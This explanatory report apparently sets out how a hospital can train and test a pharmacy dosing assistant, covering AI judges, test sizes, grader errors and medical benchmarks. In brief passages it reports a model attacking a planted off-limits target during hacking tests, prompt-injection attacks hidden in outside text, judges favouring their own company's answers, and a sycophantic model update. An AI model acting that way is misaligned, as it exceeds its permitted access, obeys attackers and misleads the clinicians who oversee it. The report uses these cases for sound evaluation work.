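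Overall agreement can also hide failures on rare categories, as it did with the pharmacists' safety flags. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used three AI judges to decide whether AI models had given in to simulated emergency patients. The judges' majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians (kappas of 0.96 and 0.94). But the clinicians labeled 5% and 11% of the conversations as avoidance, a category the AI panel never used.

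The developer should therefore test a judge on answers that pharmacists have checked against the dosing guide, including many harmful ones, and report misses and false alarms separately. It should also test the judge on each criterion by itself, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends. That paper cites a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria.

### AI judges that choose the better answer

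Judging without written criteria saves the most expert time, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the closest clinical test, *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring medical answers on 50 cases. Scores from a judge with case-specific criteria correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54. For a judge that gave each answer an overall score, the correlation was 0.26, which could be due to chance. The second judge tended to give high scores, which Yan and colleagues attribute to it favoring longer answers and missing safety hazards.

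With only 50 cases, both correlations are rough, and the judge scored answers one at a time instead of choosing between two. Still, the result supports giving judges explicit criteria, which also let a pharmacist see where a judgement went wrong. A bare preference doesn't show this, and Wu found that some judges will accept a false account of what they chose.

### Are AI judges better than raters?

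Supporters of AI judges argue that they are cheaper, more consistent and now better than many raters. The evidence is clear that they are cheaper, and there is good evidence that they are more consistent. When Shah and colleagues' judge scored the same note twice with a clinician's rubric, the median difference between the scores was zero. This consistency removes much of the random error, but not the mistakes the judge makes every time.

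Whether AI judges are more accurate than human raters depends on which raters they replace. DeepMind's fact-checker was clearly more accurate than online workers when researchers compared both with carefully checked labels. For professionals, most of the evidence is about agreement rather than accuracy. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), for example, a group of AI judges agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. That could mean the AI was more accurate, or only more consistent.

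Critics reply that AI judges share blind spots with the models they assess. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested this by cutting off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations, so that a safe answer would express suitable doubt or ask for the missing facts. Four models answered, and a model from each of the same four companies judged the answers. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers to be overconfident, whereas the other three judges put the figure at 30%. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards all the models, but after allowing for that, it still favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points. The judges' tendency to favour their own company's model was statistically significant for the four companies taken together, but not for GPT-5.5 alone.

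Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70% of a sample of 50 answers, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges approved the same 31 answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one about a sixth. The study was small, and many of the shortened questions could still be answered safely. But the pharmacy has a similar problem with questions that leave out kidney function, and the study shows that even a unanimous AI panel can approve answers a clinician would reject.

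AI judges can be stricter than clinicians as well as more lenient. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a group of AI judges was stricter on most of six qualities, and GPT-5.1 was also stricter in *ClinConsensus*. The developer therefore has to measure whether a judge is too strict or too lenient on each task, and repeat the measurement after changing the model. Newer judges may well make fewer errors than those in these studies.

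Critics also say that AI advice weakens people's independence. The experiments with assisted raters support this, although the effect depends on what people see and when. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on AI if they had to make a decision before seeing its advice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a persuasive explanation may lead raters to defer every time, which would defeat the purpose of having them.

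On balance, an AI judge can reasonably replace lay raters for checking facts it can look up, and experts for applying narrow criteria on which it has passed a test. The case for letting it decide alone which answer is safer is much weaker, because training magnifies consistent mistakes about safety, and a judge that agrees with clinicians overall could still be making them.

### A division of labour for the pharmacy

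| Work | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Compare every stated dose with the hospital's guide | A program |
| Look for unsupported statements and missing items on the pharmacists' checklist | Two AI critics from different companies, neither of which made the assistant's underlying model |
| Mark routine answers for layout, length and other narrow criteria | An AI judge, after it has matched senior pharmacists on each criterion |
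| Decide whether each answer is safe and accurate, and which is better | A pharmacist, before seeing any AI output |
| Settle flagged answers, safety labels changed after a critique and questions the guide doesn't cover | At least two pharmacists |

The AI critics only flag possible errors. An answer with no flags still goes to a pharmacist, because the critics may have missed an omission. The pharmacist labels the two answers using the question and the dosing guide, and the software locks this first label before showing anything else.

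If a critic flags an answer that the pharmacist has marked safe, the software shows the suspected fault and the relevant passage from the guide, but no verdict or confidence score. For example, the critic might flag an answer on enoxaparin because it never mentions kidney function. The pharmacist can keep or change the label, and the developer stores both the original and final labels. A second pharmacist judges the answer without seeing the critique or the first pharmacist's label. If the two still disagree, a senior pharmacist reviews everything, including the critique and earlier labels, and decides. High-risk questions, such as those about blood thinners or methotrexate, still get five separate ratings.

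The developer should also have pharmacists judge a random tenth of the comparisons without AI help, to see how much the critiques change the labels. It can attach false critiques to some check items to find pharmacists who accept whatever the critic reports. If critiques lead pharmacists to correct 60 wrong labels but change 40 right ones to wrong, the net gain is only 20, which may not justify the time. Because the benefit can fade with practice, the developer should repeat this count every week or two. The ban on raters' own chatbots stays in place.

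## Testing the trained system against its reliability requirement

After training, the hospital has to test whether the assistant produces fewer than 1 harmful failure in 1,000 answers. The test requires several thousand questions and a separate check on the pharmacists who grade the answers.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the hospital draws n questions at random from those its pharmacists ask, and finds no harmful failure among the answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since −log 0.05 is about 3,

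95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Small trials can't come close to this. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on preset safety grounds. With 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could be as high as 3%. The physicians did correct or add to as many as six conversations. Pennic's *HLTH26* (2026) describes an evaluation in which reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's actions clinically safe across 325 simulated tasks in patient records, such as drafting ibuprofen instructions for a child's carer. If three tasks were not rated safe, the true rate of such tasks could be as high as 2.4%.

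A test that allows no failures also rejects many good assistants. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 answers, ten times better than the limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 cases. A larger test can allow a few failures and give the same assurance:

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
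|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |

In every row, an assistant exactly at the limit passes about 5% of the time. The hospital has to choose its row before the test starts and cap the number of attempts, because an assistant at the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five tests. Each new attempt needs new questions, since the developer will have used the old failures to improve the model.

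The test cases must also be independent. If 3,000 questions are rewordings of 300 originals, and the assistant gets all versions of a question right or all of them wrong, the test counts as only 300 cases and the upper bound on the error rate is 1%.

### When graders make mistakes

If graders miss a fifth of harmful failures, a test that finds no failures must cover 3 / (0.8 × 0.001), or 3,750, answers. If the grader is a single pharmacist who catches only 40% of them, the test must cover 7,500. Three pharmacists reading independently would catch 78% between them, which cuts the test to about 3,800 answers but requires about 11,500 judgements. Having one pharmacist read each of 7,500 answers therefore takes fewer judgements, as long as the hospital has that many questions, though neither plan can detect a failure that no pharmacist recognises.

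False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and graders catch 80% of failures but also flag 2% of good answers. They then flag

0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.0208

or about 2.1% of all answers, and about 96% of these flags are false. The graders would flag 2.0% of answers from a flawless assistant and about 2.2% from one that failed at twice the permitted rate. In a test of 3,750 answers, that is 75, 78 or 81 flags for the flawless assistant, the one at the limit and the one at twice the limit, and chance alone can move the count by about 17 either way.

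If the hospital subtracted the expected false alarms, it would still need about 90,000 test answers to give a flawless assistant a 50% chance of passing, even if it knew that graders wrongly flag exactly 2% of good answers. Small errors in that 2% also matter. If the real figure were 1.9%, the same flags would imply a failure rate of 0.23% instead of 0.1%.

The same problem makes published safety figures hard to interpret. Doctors tested ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's chatbot for medical professionals, in 6,924 conversations before its release and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. If each conversation counts once, about 28 did not get that rating. That is four times the hospital's limit, but some of the 28 may have been harmless inaccuracies or false alarms, and the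 doctors may have missed other errors.

The remedy is to check every flag. For the pharmacy, two senior pharmacists can look up the dose for each flagged answer, and only the failures they confirm count towards the result. If each reviewer spends five minutes per answer at $150 an hour, checking 78 flags costs about $2,000, compared with $47,000 for the first reading of all 3,750 answers.

Adjudicating flagged answers doesn't catch the failures that graders passed, so someone should also recheck a sample of the passed answers. This sample can reveal a kind of error that the first graders don't know about, but it is too small to certify the system. If a second pharmacist finds no failures in 500 passed answers, up to 0.6% of all passed answers could still be harmful, which is six times the limit.

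To measure how many failures the graders catch, the hospital can mix known harmful answers into the ones they grade. If they catch 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 71% to 87%. A cautious hospital would assume a catch rate of 71% and require about 4,200 clean cases. The harmful answers should be real mistakes by earlier versions of the assistant rather than planted errors.

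### Several answers to the same question

A language model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. HealthBench's worst-of-k score accounts for this. The model answers each question k times, and its lowest scores on each question are averaged over all questions. The hospital can adapt this by counting a question as failed if any of the k answers is harmful.

Assistants with the same failure rate on single answers can get very different results:

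| Where the assistant fails | Harmful single answers | Questions with a harmful answer among 16 |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| On 1 question in 100, 10% of the time | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| On 1 question in 1,000, every time | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pattern of failures suggests what to repair. An assistant that always fails on the same question probably lacks a fact or misreads the guide, and new training data can correct that. Occasional errors that can occur on any question are harder to train away, so a program that checks each dose before the pharmacist sees it may help more.

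Repeating a question is most useful when the hospital already considers it dangerous. If the assistant gets such a question wrong 10% of the time, one answer has a 10% chance of revealing the fault and 16 answers have an 81% chance. The repeats don't count towards the 3,000 independent cases.

The same approach can measure resistance to attack, since an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the security company Gray Swan in which text from an outside source contained hidden instructions to do something harmful. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

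### Rare and adversarial questions

A system can meet an overall limit and still fail often on the most dangerous questions. Suppose 5% of the pharmacists' questions concern high-risk drugs such as blood thinners and methotrexate. An assistant that fails on 1.5% of those questions and 0.02% of the rest has an overall failure rate of 0.94 per 1,000, which meets the limit. Yet about 1 in 67 of its answers on high-risk drugs could seriously harm a patient.

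A random sample of 3,750 questions would include only about 190 on high-risk drugs. Even if the assistant answered all of these safely, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe answers to high-risk questions would be 1.6%. The hospital should therefore set a separate limit for these questions and test it on a separate sample. If that limit is also 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs another 3,000 high-risk questions, all answered safely.

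Pharmacists should also write questions designed to make the assistant fail. They might ask for a daily dose of methotrexate for arthritis, give a weight in pounds instead of kilograms, leave out the patient's kidney function, or insist that a wrong dose is right. Developers can then fix the fault behind each confirmed failure.

Passing adversarial tests is limited evidence of reliability. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted services.

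### What a comparison with doctors can establish

Published medical benchmarks often compare a model with doctors. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, contains 525 conversations about consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and a rubric for each, with several levels of physician scoring. The Decoder reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and that OpenAI included 3.5 times the usual share of the hardest conversations.

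| Answers from | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |

The last three scores come from the system card and are adjusted for length, with 1.47 points taken off for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without the adjustment, Astra scored 68.2. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the tests. A hospital needs to check its test software against known answers, just as it does with its labelling software.

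The models' lead over the physicians is impressive, especially since doctors chose many of the questions to be difficult for models. But OpenAI designed the benchmark and tested its own products on it. The hospital also can't convert an average score into a rate of harmful failures.

Good models can also start to score about the same on older tests. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, the point at which inconsistent grading hides further improvement. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the adjusted score rose by only 1.8 points on HealthBench but by 12.9 on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench Consensus, which is limited to criteria that physicians had agreed on, both models scored about 95.5. The remaining 4.5 points or so could reflect real failures, grading errors or both.

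*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the physicians' score depends heavily on their working conditions. The benchmark contains 5,620 real consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online hospital, each with at least one image from the patient. The researchers stopped each consultation at a difficult point and had 19 models write the doctor's next reply. An AI judge scored the replies against rubrics that a language model had drafted and physicians had revised.

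Across the whole benchmark, the doctors' original replies scored higher than any model's. JD Health expects doctors to reply within about 20 seconds, so for 200 cases the researchers also collected replies from doctors who had ample time and reference materials.

| Replies to the same 200 cases | Score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ample time and references | 60.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 |
| Doctors' original replies | 50.3 |
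| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5 |

A company could truthfully advertise that Claude Opus 4.7 matched practising doctors on these cases, even though it scored more than 9 points below doctors who had time to think. The rubrics may have somewhat favoured both the model and the original doctors, because the model wrote the first drafts using the original doctor's reply.

Careful doctors scored well below the best models on HealthBench Professional but well above them on MedRealMM. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. MedRealMM requires a short reply based on a patient's photographs or test reports, and its rubrics enforce a length limit, whereas HealthBench Professional was written for conversations with a chatbot. The models and doctors also differed between the two benchmarks.

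Where the models lost points matters most for a hospital. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more of the desirable criteria than the doctors' original replies did, but they also received more penalties for errors such as unsafe advice and unsupported claims. The gap was widest when the doctor needed to ask for more information, with the original replies scoring about 70 and every model scoring below 50. The pharmacy assistant faces the same difficulty when a question omits the patient's kidney function.

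OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the opposite result for the company's own chatbot. A panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs and failed to ask for needed context less often than doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference. The two studies used different questions, models and doctors, so a hospital can't use either one to predict how its own assistant will behave when a fact is missing.

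Comparisons also need the same graders throughout. When physicians and three AI judges scored the same Claude answers in MedRealMM, the physicians gave an average of 59.5 and the judges between 49.3 and 52.7. If a hospital had physicians grade the model and an AI judge grade its staff, the difference in graders alone could give the model a lead of several points.

The hospital can build its own baseline by having pharmacists answer some of the test questions, once under normal time pressure and once with as much time as they need. Senior pharmacists should grade these answers together with the assistant's, without knowing who wrote which. The comparison helps the hospital decide whether the assistant is worth using, but the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies even if the assistant does better than the staff.

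### Declining and referring in daily use

In use, the assistant should ask for any missing fact that would change the dose. It should refer the pharmacist to a named colleague when the dosing guide doesn't cover the question, when its dose conflicts with the guide, or when its confidence is below the threshold the hospital set through its penalties for wrong answers. If the question is urgent, that colleague should be on duty, since a late dose can also do harm.

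Referrals reduce the failure rate only if the assistant refers the questions it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it would fail on 2 questions in 1,000, and it refers 100 of them. If those 100 include 60% of the failures, it fails on an average of 0.8 of the remaining 900, or about 0.9 per 1,000, and meets the limit. If it refers questions at random, the rate stays at 2 per 1,000. The hospital should have pharmacists review what the assistant would have answered to a sample of referred questions. If nearly all of those answers would have been safe and useful, and few failures are among them, the assistant is referring too many questions or the wrong ones.

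### Turning incidents into training data

Suppose a pharmacist asks for a dose of enoxaparin for a patient with "CrCl 20", which indicates severe kidney impairment, and the assistant gives the normal dose. The developer should save the same details about this error as for a training judgement. A pharmacist then writes the correct answer, which can be used for supervised fine-tuning.

The developer pairs harmful answers with safe ones for comparison, as it does for other risky questions. It also needs versions of the question in which CrCl is 25, 60 or 90, or the model may learn to reduce every dose of enoxaparin. Pharmacists judge all the pairs under the usual instructions. The developer keeps some versions out of training to test whether the model has learned the rule or only memorised the case.

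OpenAI similarly reruns conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, checking whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The company warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone, so the results don't show how often the model errs in ordinary use. OpenAI also turns physicians' reviews into rubrics. By June 2026, the physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses.

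### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version tested. The hospital should repeat the full test when the developer retrains the assistant or its supplier changes the underlying model. After a smaller change, such as a new edition of the dosing guide, it can rerun the stored incidents and the questions about affected drugs. It also needs new test questions if the assistant's users change. Staff on a children's ward, for example, would ask about doses that staff on an adult ward never need.

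Between tests, a pharmacist can review a random sample of live answers. Reviewing 20 answers a day, at five minutes each, takes 100 minutes and costs $250. At that pace, 3,750 answers take about six months, so the review can confirm a stable system's rate but is too slow to catch a sudden decline.

Automatic monitoring can respond sooner. OpenAI reports that, according to monitors on live traffic, the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Such a monitor can reveal a trend if the monitor itself doesn't change, but it can't count the mistakes it misses. The pharmacy could track how often its dose-checking program raises an alarm and investigate any jump.

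### Why users' ratings can't replace expert review

Users' ratings cost little to collect and arrive every day, but pharmacists often ask about a dose because they don't know it. They may give a thumbs-up to a clear, confident answer and learn days later, or never, that it was wrong. Their ratings can still record whether the answer was convenient. Pennic reports that in the evaluation of Astra in patient records, physicians called its work very or extremely helpful in 93% of their assessments, and that this measure was separate from the safety rating.

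Ratings also contain very few reports of serious errors. The hospital's pharmacists ask about 6,000 questions a month, so an assistant that just meets the limit gives about 6 harmful answers a month. If pharmacists rate 10% of answers and recognise 30% of the harmful ones, they will give a harmful answer a thumbs-down once every five or six months. If 5% of all ratings are negative, they will also give about 30 thumbs-downs a month for other reasons, mostly length, layout or unwanted caveats.

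Training on these ratings would therefore make the assistant more polite but do almost nothing to make its doses more accurate. It could also make the assistant more agreeable, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Pharmacists should be able to report a suspected error separately from rating an answer, and a senior pharmacist should look up the dose before any report becomes a label.
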